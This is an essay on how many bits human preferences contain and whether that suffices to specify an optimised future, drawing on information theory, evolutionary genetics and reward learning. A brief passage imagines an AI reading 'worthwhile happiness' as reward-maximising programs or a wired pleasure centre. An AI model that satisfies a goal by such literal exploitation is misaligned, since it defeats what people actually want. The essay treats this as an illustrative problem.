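# How much information human preferences contain, and whether it is enough to specify a utopia

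## The claim, and what it means to measure preferences in bits

The information content of human preferences is the amount of data needed to specify which outcomes people rank above which others. The question of how large it is comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial agents pursue what people want. A very capable agent brings about whatever outcome ranks highest under its instructions, so it matters how long those instructions need to be. Nobody will correctly write out a vast body of preference data by hand. If preferences contain very little data, writing them out is easier, but they may also leave open most of what such an agent could build.

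The better-known view is that human preferences contain a vast amount of information. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, argues that an AI would need a large amount of information in its preferences to act rightly without observing humans any further. He points to a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, adventure and a good reputation, and Yudkowsky doubts that one page of code could capture it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, claiming that relevant values multiply without limit once people start reflecting on them. A less common view is that human preferences contain little beyond a few evolved drives (innate motivations such as hunger, fear, lust, attachment and the wish for status), and that this limits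 how complicated a future anyone can specify from them.

Suppose a woman has a perfectly obedient agent that can do nearly anything physics allows. She tells it everything she wants: food she likes, no illness, safety for her children, a long marriage, work that her neighbours respect, concerts, an end to war. The agent delivers all of it, to her and to everyone with a similar list. Then she asks whether the list also settles what the civilisation around her should look like. Should it hold ten billion people or ten trillion? Should they live in cities or on separate worlds, keep their bodies, have kings? Some of her wishes bear on this a little (concerts need musicians). For most of these questions, though, she may find either that the answer is just one of her wishes extended for ever, such as more safety and more children, or that she has no answer.

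The usual worry about such a list is that she left something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models this problem formally, assuming that a human cares about many attributes of the world and cannot feasibly list them all for a machine. The argument here assumes that her list is complete and concerns how much information it contains.

### The argument

1. Preferences get their information only from the genome and from experience.
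2. The genome's share is small.
3. What experience adds is mostly fact or noise, and little of it is value information.
4. An optimised future, meaning the outcome that a very capable agent would produce by maximising a given set of preferences, can reflect no more value information than the preferences hold.

So, beyond satisfying basic desires, human preferences either yield a simple future or leave the future undetermined.

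The premises are not equally secure. The claim that information comes only from genome and experience is nearly a truism, provided that "experience" covers everything that happens to a person after conception, including accidents in the wiring of the brain. The size of the genome's share is a biological question, and there are numbers for it. The argument depends mostly on the premise about experience, which requires separating value information from facts and noise. *Value information* is the part of a description that settles which outcomes are better, as opposed to facts about how the world works. For example, a parent who learns the fact that penicillin kills bacteria will want it for a sick child, but the parent already wanted the child to live. *Noise* is detail that arose by accident and could have been different without serving the person any worse.

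A long specification can consist mostly of facts. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) lists email drafting and translation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify, and reports a conjecture that many tasks cannot be formally described in under a million lines of code. Many of those lines would presumably describe languages and customs, which would add to the specification's length without adding information about anyone's preferences.

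The premise about optimised futures is closely related to a known theorem. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, a comparison of the two main theories of information, that processing one object cannot increase the information it carries about another. This holds for random variables and, up to a limited precision, for individual strings. An agent that computes on the woman's list for a million years therefore ends with no more information about her wishes than the list held at the start, unless it observes her again. The theorem doesn't imply that this limit is low, since a specification of b bits can distinguish up to 2^b futures, and a thousand bits can distinguish far more futures than there are atoms in the observable universe. A future with little value information in it also need not look plain.

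"Undetermined" needs care too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes several ways in which someone can fail to rank two things. Sometimes more knowledge or thought would settle the ranking in exactly one way. Sometimes it could be settled in several ways, and then the ranking is undetermined. And sometimes nothing would settle it, as when a person cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances is worse than the death of one friend. If reflection would lead the woman to exactly one answer about kings, that answer was already implicit in her preferences (or in the facts she lacked), so her lack of an answer today doesn't show that the question is undetermined. The argument requires questions that would remain open, or that she could settle in several ways, however hard she thought.

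The whole argument seems to have no canonical statement. David Manheim came closest in a 2018 forum essay, arguing that human values are complex only because people have already met their simple needs, and that noise drives much of what remains. Wei Dai accepted in 2010 that human values are complex but argued that they might still produce a simple future, because people may keep wanting more of only a few of the things they value as resources grow. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), Gunnar Zarncke proposed that evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels, and said he was confident in the direction but not in the numbers. The rest of the support comes from evolutionary biology and work on learning preferences from data.

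### Several answers to "how much"

Here, a *preference* is a disposition to rank one outcome above another, whether or not the person has stated it. A *utility function* assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that utility functions can express any preferences that are complete (they rank every pair of outcomes) and transitive (they never form a cycle). Real people's preferences can fail both conditions. Different utility functions can also lead to the same choices. If all the numbers are positive, squaring them gives a different function but doesn't change any choice between outcomes that are certain. The sizes of the differences between the numbers matter when the agent has to gamble, because it then needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

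Suppose a man cares only that orchestras everywhere play a particular symphony, and that its score takes a million bits when compressed as much as possible. How much information do his preferences contain?

*Shannon information* depends on what the reader expected. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the average over all possible messages is the entropy of the source. With N equally likely messages, the entropy is log₂ N. If everyone knows that the man wants one of two symphonies, each equally likely, then learning which one takes one bit. Grünwald and Vitányi use the same contrast, noting that a source with only two messages has at most one bit of entropy, even though both messages can be arbitrarily complicated.

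The *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a thing is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer. It doesn't depend on probabilities. The man's preferences have a description length of about a million bits, plus the length of a short program that ranks futures by how often the piece gets played.

*Conditional description length* is the description length for a reader who already has some other data. If the reader has a library of a million scores that includes this one, a twenty-bit catalogue number is enough to specify it.

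*Feature dimension* is the number of independent quantities needed to predict someone's preferences, given a reader who already understands those quantities. Here it is one. It is a count, not a measure in bits, and people easily mistake a low dimension for a short description. A commenter on Zarncke's post warned against this mistake by pointing out that a language model may well have just one internal direction for "elephant", but that doesn't mean a single 16-bit number would convey elephants to an alien who had never heard of them. The number works only because the rest of the model already represents the concept.

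So the same man's preferences can be measured as one bit, a million bits, twenty bits or one dimension, and all four answers are correct. Measurements of the information in real DNA vary in the same way. In *How Much Information is in DNA?*, the science writer Dynomight estimates that one person's DNA takes about 12 billion bits to store. The best compression without outside help reduces this to about 4.6 billion, which is an upper limit on description length. A reader who already has a reference genome needs fewer than 120 million bits to reconstruct the individual's DNA, and Dynomight treats this as the Shannon figure. This lowest figure excludes what all humans share, which is most of what makes the DNA human.

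The low-information claim has the same problem. Describing how one person's preferences differ from a neighbour's may take few bits, but that number doesn't measure how much information their preferences share. The measure that best fits the argument is conditional description length, which is how much more information someone who knows the facts would need to determine which outcomes are better. The answer depends on which facts are allowed. If they include every fact about human brains, the person might need only a pointer to the relevant ones.

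### The reference computer, noise and time

Yudkowsky states his thesis in terms of description length, so the fine print of that measure bears on both sides. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, write it as

K(x) = min { l(p) + l(y) : p(y) = x },

the smallest total length of a program p and an input y such that p, run on y, prints x and halts. The conditional version, K(x|y), lets the program read y for free. A string of ten thousand 1s has a tiny K, since a one-line loop prints it. So do the first million digits of π. Most strings have no such shortcut. Of all strings of a given length, a program can save more than ten bits on fewer than one in a thousand. Nothing confines the measure to strings, either. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) defines it for functions, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) applies it to utility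 functions, as the bits required to specify one on a given machine.

The length of a string's shortest description depends on the machine, or programming language, that runs it. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of a string's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the languages but not on the string. This is because a compiler written in the first language can run programs written in the second, so any description in the second also works in the first once the compiler is added to it.

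Human preferences are one fixed object, so the constant difference between description languages can dominate the result, although it stops mattering for strings that grow without end. Anyone can design a language in which a single symbol stands for everything humans want, and in that language human preferences take almost no bits to specify. Grünwald and Vitányi write that a statement of the form K(a) = b "is not very meaningful", and the claim that human preferences contain only so many bits has that form. The claim becomes useful when it compares two things in the same language, or when the language is an ordinary one that nobody designed with human wants in mind and the figure is large compared with the length of any plausible compiler.

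There is also no program that can find K for every string, but compressing a string with an existing method gives an upper limit. Someone who thinks preferences are simple can therefore prove it, in principle, by producing a short description of them. Someone who thinks they are complex can point to failed attempts and to the rarity of compressible strings, but in general can't prove that no shorter description exists.

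Noise raises description length as much as meaning does, so a string of coin tosses scores about as high as any string of the same length can. Kolmogorov proposed splitting a description into a structural part, which captures the pattern, and a random remainder, and counting only the structure as meaningful. The premise about experience amounts to saying that this remainder is large in human preferences. But the remainder can include things that matter to people, such as a father's attachment to his particular child, which a compression program would treat as an arbitrary detail.

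Finally, description length ignores computing time. Yudkowsky imagines a very small program, a machine with a hundred states, that picks out human value by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one like ours. Human value would then have a tiny description length. He rules such programs out because the computation is unrealistic and because it would do terrible things to the species it discarded. A commenter on Zarncke's post argues similarly that a few bits would be enough with unlimited computing, since simple physical laws generate both the brain's reward functions and everything the brain learns from. Without a limit on computing time, then, the low-information claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone build anything. It is worth arguing about only if it is restricted to computations that somebody could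 actually run.

### Ranking eight outcomes, and then a thousand

Preferences over a huge number of possible futures need not contain a huge amount of information. For example, if towns differ only in whether they are by the sea or inland, large or small, and with or without bells, there are eight possible towns. A person with wholly arbitrary tastes might rank them in any of 8! = 40,320 orders, and specifying which one takes log₂(40,320) ≈ 15.3 bits.

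Suppose the person gives each feature a fixed weight, positive or negative, and scores a town by adding up the weights of the features it has. If there are no ties, only 96 orders remain. The person likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 2^3 = 8 patterns. The three features can be ranked by importance in 3! = 6 ways. The most important feature either outweighs the other two together or doesn't, which gives 2 cases for each ranking. That makes 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 orders, and log₂(96) is about 6.6 bits.

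The mathematician Diane Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, counted the orders that fixed weights can produce for up to seven features. She took every weight as positive and treated orders that differ only in the naming of the features as one. OEIS's *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the same counts. Putting the names and the signs back in gives these figures:

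| Yes/no features | Outcomes | Bits for an arbitrary ranking | Bits if each feature has a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15.3 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 44.3 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 117.7 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 296 | 32.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 716 | 47.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8,770 | under 120 |

For ten features, an upper bound is enough. Treat the ten weights as a point in ten-dimensional space. Comparing two towns means checking whether a sum of the weights, each multiplied by 1, −1 or 0, is above or below zero. The points where that sum equals zero form a flat sheet through the origin, which cuts the space in two. There are m = (3^10 − 1)/2 = 29,524 different sheets. By a standard result, they divide the space into at most 2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, 9)] pieces, or about 2^116, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each piece corresponds to one ranking, so 117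 bits are enough to identify any ranking.

The gap between weighted and arbitrary rankings widens as the number of features, n, grows. Fine and Gill (1976), in *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations*, bounded the number of weighted rankings by a power of 3 whose exponent grows with n². The number of bits needed to specify a weighted ranking therefore grows roughly as n², compared with roughly n × 2^n for an arbitrary one. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) states more generally that no scheme can store every possible preference relation compactly, for information-theoretic reasons, but that schemes that exploit structure can store many of them in far less space than a full list of outcomes would need.

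Fixed weights are certainly too simple to describe human preferences. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) describes a shopper who wants buns if she can also buy burgers but would rather have nothing than buns alone, so no single weight for buns fits her preferences. Interactions like this take extra bits to specify. Giving every pair of the ten features its own additional weight brings the total to 55 weights, and the same kind of counting gives a ceiling of under 800 bits, less than a tenth of the 8,770. Preferences take far more bits only when features interact in large groups with no pattern.

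Preferences over gambles also add information. An agent that must choose between gambles on the eight towns needs a number for each town. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so six of the eight numbers are free. At ten bits each, they take sixty bits, compared with at most 15.3 for the ranking alone.

The largest omission is the information needed to define the features. The table assumes a reader who already knows what a bell is, and a similar assumption is much harder to grant for "worthwhile happiness". Yudkowsky imagines explaining the phrase to an AI that first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs on high reward, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones did not imply. Two people could agree that someone's preferences weigh ten features and that the weights take 120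 bits to specify, yet disagree by millions of bits about the total, because one counts the definitions and the other takes them as given. Evolution had to supply both the weights and the definitions, since a genome that makes an animal want food must determine how strongly it wants food and also give the brain some way to recognise it.

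## How much information evolution could have put into human drives

Everything innate in human motivation develops from a fertilised egg, and most of the information in the egg is in its DNA. The genome's storage capacity therefore limits how much information innate human preferences can contain. Natural selection sets a second limit, because it adds information to the genome at a limited rate and must also counteract the damage from mutation. The storage limit is easy to calculate, but biologists have argued about the limits on selection since the 1960s, and their estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about two thousand.

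### What the genome can store

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each base pair can take four values, which is two bits, so the copy holds 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A person carries two nearly identical copies, which is why the figure given earlier was twelve billion bits. According to Dynomight, the best compression without a reference genome saves about 25 percent, which leaves about 580 megabytes.

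Most of this DNA probably does little. Selection tends to remove changes to DNA that matters, so biologists look for sequences that change more slowly than chance would predict. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, say that less than 15 percent of the human genome is under detectable selection, citing a 2014 study that put the share at 8.2 percent. At two bits per base pair, 8.2 to 15 percent of the genome is 64 to 116 megabytes. A blog post, *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, assumes that at most 10 to 15 percent could be relevant, which gives 75 to 115 megabytes.

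These figures could be too high, because different sequences often do the same job. Three bases can form 64 different triplets, which is six bits, but in a protein-coding gene each triplet specifies only one of twenty amino acids or a stop signal, which takes 4.4 bits. The figures could also be too low, because selection may favour one base over another too weakly for tests to detect. Hledík and colleagues point out that many such positions together could hold a considerable amount of information.

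Dynomight proposes a measure that avoids counting bases, namely the shortest compressed DNA that would still grow into a person who looked and behaved the same. Nobody knows this number. Dynomight guesses that between 75 and 98 percent of the DNA could go, which would leave 30 to 375 megabytes out of the twelve billion bits. (The essay prints 60 to 750 megabytes, but it multiplies by two bits per base twice.)

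It is harder to say how much of this information concerns motivation. The blog post leaves open how much of the relevant genome describes parts of the body other than the brain. The genome has no separate section for fear, since the same gene may help build the brain, the gut and the skin. But if one percent of a hundred megabytes specified drives, that would still be one megabyte, or eight million bits.

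Counting connections gives a smaller number. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which regulate hunger, body temperature and much else, contain hundreds or perhaps a few thousand distinct groups of cells. Some innate rules are connections between two of these groups, such as one that makes an underfed animal burn less energy keeping warm. Specifying which group connects to which, out of a thousand groups, takes about 20 bits, so ten thousand such rules would take 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. This estimate assumes a reader who already knows what each group does, and it leaves out the strength of each connection and the circuits that recognise food or a threatening face.

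Both numbers are illustrations, but they help assess the premise that the genome's share is small. A megabyte is tiny compared with a brain or a modern computer program, but it is about the length of a long novel and vastly more than the 800 bits that were enough to weight ten features and all their pairs. The storage limit alone therefore doesn't limit innate motivation to a short list of drives.

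### How fast selection can add information

Selection may not have filled all the room available for information. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic arrangement would occur by chance. He found that information accumulates in proportion to the *substitutional load*, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces the old one. He put the load at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated on the order of 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

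*A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) restates a similar result from 1995, that selection pressure limits how fast the genetic information expressed in a species' traits can grow, typically to a small fraction of a bit per generation.

The popular version of the rule allows one bit per generation. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, explained the rule with two parents who have sixteen children, of whom two survive to breed. Selection has kept one in eight, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For mammals he assumed roughly one bit, as if selection removed half of each generation, and he stressed that this is the total for the whole gene pool. Counting embryos lost before birth doesn't change the result much. If two out of twelve conceptions lead to breeding adults, the figure is 2.6 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many offspring.

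Sexual recombination lets selection add far more than the roughly one bit per generation it would add otherwise. Suppose each animal's genome has 10^8 positions, each set at random to right or wrong. The animals average 50 million right settings, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If the worse half dies, the survivors average about 4,000 more right settings than the whole population did. Their offspring keep this higher average, and mixing the parents' genomes restores some of the variation that selection works on. The gain per generation grows with the square root of the genome's size, a result the physicist David MacKay derived in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*.

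Yudkowsky objected in the comments to his post that MacKay was counting bits as a hard drive stores them. He couldn't see how removing half the animals could add more than one bit to the population's gene frequencies. He is right about the first generation of the example, in which each of the 10^8 positions moves from 50 percent right to 50.004 percent. A position that is right with probability p holds about 2(p − ½)²/ln 2 bits when p is close to one half, so all the positions together gain less than half a bit.

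But the information grows with the square of the shift. After a hundred similar generations, each position is right 50.4 percent of the time and the total is about 4,600 bits, compared with 100 bits under the one-bit rule. This calculation assumes a large population, thorough mixing and positions that contribute to fitness independently, so real populations will gain less information. It still shows that one bit per generation isn't a general law of information theory.

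Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that covers both cases. They measure information as the difference, in bits, between the states a population would probably reach with selection and those it would probably reach without it. If D is that information, its gain in one generation obeys

ΔD ≤ k × N × C,

where N is the population size and C, the cost of selection, measures how unequally the different genotypes reproduce. (If half the population leaves no offspring and the rest do equally well, C is 1.) The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection chooses both parents.

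The older limits are smaller by a factor of N because they assume strong selection. If only the carriers of a new gene can breed, the gene takes over in a single generation, and the population gains just one bit per unit of cost. A gene with a very slight advantage can bring up to N bits per unit of cost, because most of the cost of strong selection goes into how the gene spreads and little into whether it eventually takes over. Hledík and colleagues give the example of an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, for which the bound is 600 bits per generation, or a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. They think it unlikely that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier adaptation.

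### How much selection can keep

Yudkowsky tried to calculate how large a genome could get before harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. In mammals, about one base in 10^8 is copied wrongly per generation. He assumed that every harmful mutation eventually causes one death, however mild its effect, because a milder mutation spreads to more animals before it kills one. With one bit of selection per generation, mammals could then maintain at most about 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

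Yudkowsky later withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation. A simulation he wrote to check the argument didn't give the expected result, and Wei Dai, who rewrote it in a faster language, reported that the amount of supportable information rose with the inverse *square* of the mutation rate. If that held in general, the whole human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky still thought evolution has limits of this kind, noting that species don't visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

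The flaw in this argument is that one death can remove many mutations at once. Suppose all 3.1 billion bases mattered. A child inherits two copies of the genome, so it would have about sixty new harmful mutations, far more than selection could remove one death at a time. But recombination spreads mutations unevenly among offspring. If animals carry M harmful mutations on average, the number varies by about √M, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by a similar amount. Selection can therefore remove sixty mutations per generation once each animal carries about six thousand, or roughly one per million bases. Real selection doesn't sort animals so strictly by their number of mutations, so the example proves only that the 25-megabyte ceiling doesn't follow from the mutation rate.

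Hledík and colleagues find the same contrast in their own model. Under strong selection, a population can maintain about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate. This is about nine megabytes when μ is 10^−8. Under weak selection with recombination, the figure is close to N/μ, where N is the population size. For a population of 10,000 that is 10^12 bits, far more than the genome can hold. They conclude that other factors probably limit real genomes first, and that how much information a genome can maintain at a given cost remains an open problem.

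Random drift also limits selection. In a population of N, chance mostly swamps a fitness difference well below 1/N, so selection can't reliably fix a gene whose advantage is that small, but it can make the gene slightly more common. Hledík and colleagues simulated forty organisms with a thousand genetic positions under selection too weak to settle any one of them. Each position held only 0.088 bits, but together they held 88 bits and moved the trait they controlled far from where chance would have left it. Selection could likewise set the strength of a drive, such as how easily an animal takes fright, through thousands of positions that each look nearly random.

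### What is new since the split from chimpanzees

About 300,000 generations separate living humans from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees. The rates above give very different totals for that period:

| Rate of gain | Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate | 0.29 | about 11 kilobytes |
| The one-bit rule | 1 | 37.5 kilobytes |
| The example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 22.5 megabytes |

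The one-bit rule fails for sexual species, so we can't rely on its total of under 40 kilobytes. That total would also have to cover upright walking, a larger brain, and changes in diet and disease resistance, as well as any new motives. The 22.5 megabytes comes from an example whose authors doubt that evolution achieved it, so it isn't an estimate of what happened either. The true figure probably lies between the two, but the theory doesn't determine where.

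These totals limit only how much selection could have changed innate human motivation since the split. They don't limit human drives as a whole, because hunger, fear, lust and mothers' attachment to their young are much older. A low total would still support part of the low-information argument, because whatever is distinctively human about adult values, such as a taste for justice or symphonies, would then have to come mostly from learning or from small adjustments to drives that other apes also have.

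The genome also contains information that selection did not choose. Dynomight notes that humans and chimpanzees are around 96 percent identical when insertions and deletions count as differences. The remaining four percent is some 120 million base pairs. Under the one-bit rule, selection chose at most 300,000 bits of it, and the rest arose by chance. Most of these chance differences probably do nothing, but some may affect what people enjoy without affecting how many children they have.

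A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same point with the example of a program whose author chooses only K bits and leaves the rest random. The program can depend on far more than K bits, because it also depends on the random ones. Limits on selection therefore apply only to the adapted part of human drives. The information needed to reproduce the drives exactly, accidents included, is bounded only by the storage limit. Whether the accidents count as value information depends on whether people would mind losing them, which evolutionary theory can't settle.

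### From a short genome to a large brain

A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can store. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* in his 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning*. Animals can still do a great deal at birth, so he argued that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that these rules give the animal its instincts and prepare it to learn quickly.

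Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave every neuron in a network a short label. A second, much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons as input and computed the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network on a task, fitted the small one to the result, and used the small one to generate a new large network. This method compressed several standard designs by several orders of magnitude, and the new networks sometimes performed nearly as well before training as the trained originals. Compressed wiring from networks trained on harder tasks also helped new networks learn related tasks.

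The experiments show that a short set of rules can produce a network that recognises images competently. This weakens one argument for complex innate values, which is that a brain with so many connections must have an equally elaborate inborn design. The experiments don't measure how many bits it takes to specify hunger or shame.

Genome size leaves out any information in the cell that reads the DNA, but that cell is unlikely to contain much about human wants in particular. The cell does seem to hold part of the specification for an animal, since lizard DNA in a human egg would presumably not produce a lizard. This is the problem of the reference computer again, but it matters less here because the genome encodes the proteins that make up most of the cell's machinery, and much of that machinery is common to animals that want very different things. Eggs do pass on some structure and chemical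 marks besides DNA, so the genome isn't a strict upper limit, but selection works mainly on DNA and has had less opportunity to store information elsewhere.

Another objection is that development resembles *procedural generation*, in which a video game builds an entire detailed landscape from one short number, the seed. A body likewise has far more detail than its genome, so on this view we can infer little about how complicated the adult is from the length of the genome.

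The usual reply is that this kind of expansion adds detail but no useful design. Suppose a player wants a harbour of a particular shape at a particular place, and specifying it takes a hundred bits. A generator built without regard to the player's wishes will produce that harbour for about one seed in 2^100. The player would have to search about 2^100 seeds to find it, and writing down the successful seed would take about a hundred bits, as many as specifying the harbour. Similarly, a connection that reduces heat production in a starving animal is one of a huge number of possible connections, most of them useless or harmful, so something in the DNA has to select it.

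## What learning and culture add to the drives

The limits on the genome don't apply to what a brain takes in through the senses over a lifetime. The third premise of the low-information argument is that little of this is value information. To test that, we need to know how much a person learns in total and how much of it determines which outcomes are better.

### How a simple reward trains a complicated value

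Suppose a small girl has an innate reward for sweetness, and her grandmother gives her cake whenever she visits. The girl's brain constantly predicts what she will see and hear next, and in doing so it has formed concepts of the road, the green door and the grandmother. No gene describes any of them. In a standard model of reward learning, *temporal-difference learning*, the brain also gives each situation a value V, and updates it as she moves from one situation to the next:

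V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + V(next) − V(now)].

Here r is the reward she gets on the way, and α sets how fast she learns. Suppose α is one half, the cake gives a reward of 1, and every value starts at zero. The door's value is 0.5 after the first visit, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The road comes before the door, so its value is still zero after the first visit, then rises to 0.25 after the second and 0.5 after the third. In this way, whatever reliably comes before the sugar gains value too.

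The innate rule is only that sweetness is good. A boy learns to value his grandmother's door because she gives him sweets there, and with a different grandmother he would have learned to value a different door.

So far the door is valuable only as a means to cake. If the cakes stopped, the same equation would lower the door's value again, so adult values need something more. Beren Millidge, who researches both neuroscience and machine learning, suggests a feedback loop. The cortex, which holds most learned concepts, sends signals to the areas that compute reward, so a learned concept can start to act as a reward in its own right. The same connection lets people stay calm when the snake is only a photograph. The girl may then want her grandmother's company for its own sake, even though her genes contain no information about her grandmother in particular.

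Millidge thinks that most human values form this way, mainly through language. Hunger and cold give strong signals only while they last, so a comfortable person gets little guidance from them and instead asks what one should do, answering with concepts learned by listening to other people. Approval also spreads between concepts that often occur together. Someone who supports one political position and keeps hearing it alongside another comes to support the second too, even if the two are logically independent. On this account, values are mostly linguistic concepts loosely connected to the drives. Millidge presented the account as speculation and expected many of its details to be wrong.

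The main objection to the whole low-information claim follows from this kind of learning. As a commenter on Zarncke's post argued, the length of a reward function doesn't limit the length of the values it trains, because the training data shape them too. The rule that scores a language model's predictions fits on one line, yet training by that rule produces a model with billions of numbers in it. In terms of description length,

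K(values) ≤ K(reward function) + K(learning algorithm) + K(experience) + a constant.

Only the first two terms on the right come from the genome, and the third can be enormous. The right side is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that values are complicated. The commenter doubted that values are simple, but thought they don't come close to using the brain's full capacity. The commenter added that any effective learner needs a strong bias towards simple solutions, regardless of how much information the genome can pass on. If so, human values may be somewhat simple for a reason unrelated to Zarncke's bottleneck.

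The same inequality also supports the low-information side's best reply. A reader who already has a complete record of the girl's life can drop the third term, and then the girl's values add no more information than her innate machinery does. But this reply works only if the whole record counts as fact, and no encyclopedia contains a record of her grandmother, her school and everything anyone ever said to her.

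### Can genes refer to learned concepts?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot attach a drive directly to most of what adults care about. He compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer expects the AI to learn the concept of a tree, but can't write code in advance that will find that concept inside the trained network. A child's brain learns what death is, but the concept probably doesn't form at a predictable place, so genes can't specify a connection from it to fear. Turner applied the same argument to thoughts about family, a partner's infidelity, other people's status and money already lost. Genes can, however, specify a detector for cute faces, because the nerve fibres from the eye arrive at a predictable place.

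Turner cited people who are blind from birth as evidence against the idea that important concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone. Their brains develop a very different layout, so a connection aimed at the place where sighted people represent other people would miss its target, yet blind people still care about others. He put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about other people below 4 percent, and his later revisions stayed below 10 percent.

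If Turner is right, innate circuits are fairly simple, which supports the premise that the genome's share is small. But then the content of most adult concerns has to come from experience, so the argument depends more on the third premise.

Some commenters replied that a gene can target a learned concept indirectly, through a crude cue that usually accompanies it. A newly hatched chick seems to have a circuit that responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby. This is almost always a parent, and the chick learns to recognise it and then follows only that bird. If a human or a glider appears in the first days instead, the chick follows that. Human aversion to incest apparently works similarly, by suppressing attraction to whoever was most familiar in childhood, so it can fail when siblings grow up apart. Turner answered that such circuits respond to direct sensory cues,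 which his argument already allowed for.

Either way, the chick needs very little innate information. A few hundred bits might specify "large, moving and nearby". Describing one particular hen well enough to pick her out of a flock would take many more, which the chick gets by looking at her.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has described how such cues could guide a brain. He divides it into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, and a *steering subsystem* in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem produces thoughts and plans, which the steering subsystem can't interpret. But some signals between them have a fixed innate meaning, such as those for expected taste or pain, and the steering subsystem rewards a plan when those signals are favorable. A person can therefore feel drawn to a meal they have only imagined.

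Byrnes roughly estimates that the steering subsystem would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Five thousand lines of forty characters each, compressed to two bits per character, would take 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes. That is twice the earlier estimate of 25 kilobytes for ten thousand innate connections, which is close for two such loose calculations.

### What heritability measures

In *shard theory*, Turner and Quintin Pope proposed that human values are learned habits of decision that grow out of crude innate rewards. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought this approach came too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He argued that genes can build something without locating or scanning it. A variant that happens to produce a better spine spreads through the population, and so would one that happens to make people avoid death.

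He is right that selection needs no foresight, but Turner's argument is about which circuits a gene could build at all. Unlike a spine, which forms in the same place in every embryo, the concept of death apparently forms in different places in different brains.

Miller's main evidence was *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait among people that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Heritability is about 0.4 for the main personality traits, which Miller thinks consist partly of values. He also cited moderate heritability for political, religious and moral attitudes. He said that growing up in the same household had a negligible effect on most traits, though *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on how much information distinguishes one person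 from another, puts the average effect in the 2015 analysis at 17 percent.

Miller added that heritability often rises with age, while shard theory seems to imply that it should fall as experience accumulates. The heritability of general intelligence, for example, exceeds 0.7 in adults. A rise with age is hard to explain on a strict blank-slate view. It is compatible with a learning theory, because adults choose their own friends, books and jobs, and a small innate difference in temperament may lead them to increasingly different experiences.

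A commenter who agreed with Miller that values are largely genetic objected that heritability can't establish this. Heritability concerns only the differences between people. If everyone feared death equally, there would be no differences to explain, however innate the fear was. A gene can also affect a value without containing any information about it. For example, genes that make novelty slightly more rewarding could influence how people vote.

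Heritability also corresponds to few bits. If a trait follows a bell curve and genetic effects simply add up, a person's genes carry −½ log₂(1 − h²) bits of information about it, where h² is the heritability. For h² = 0.49, this is about half a bit. A thousand such traits, if independent, would total fewer than 500 bits. Miller's evidence counts against any theory on which upbringing alone makes people's values differ, but we can infer very little from it about how much innate detail all humans share.

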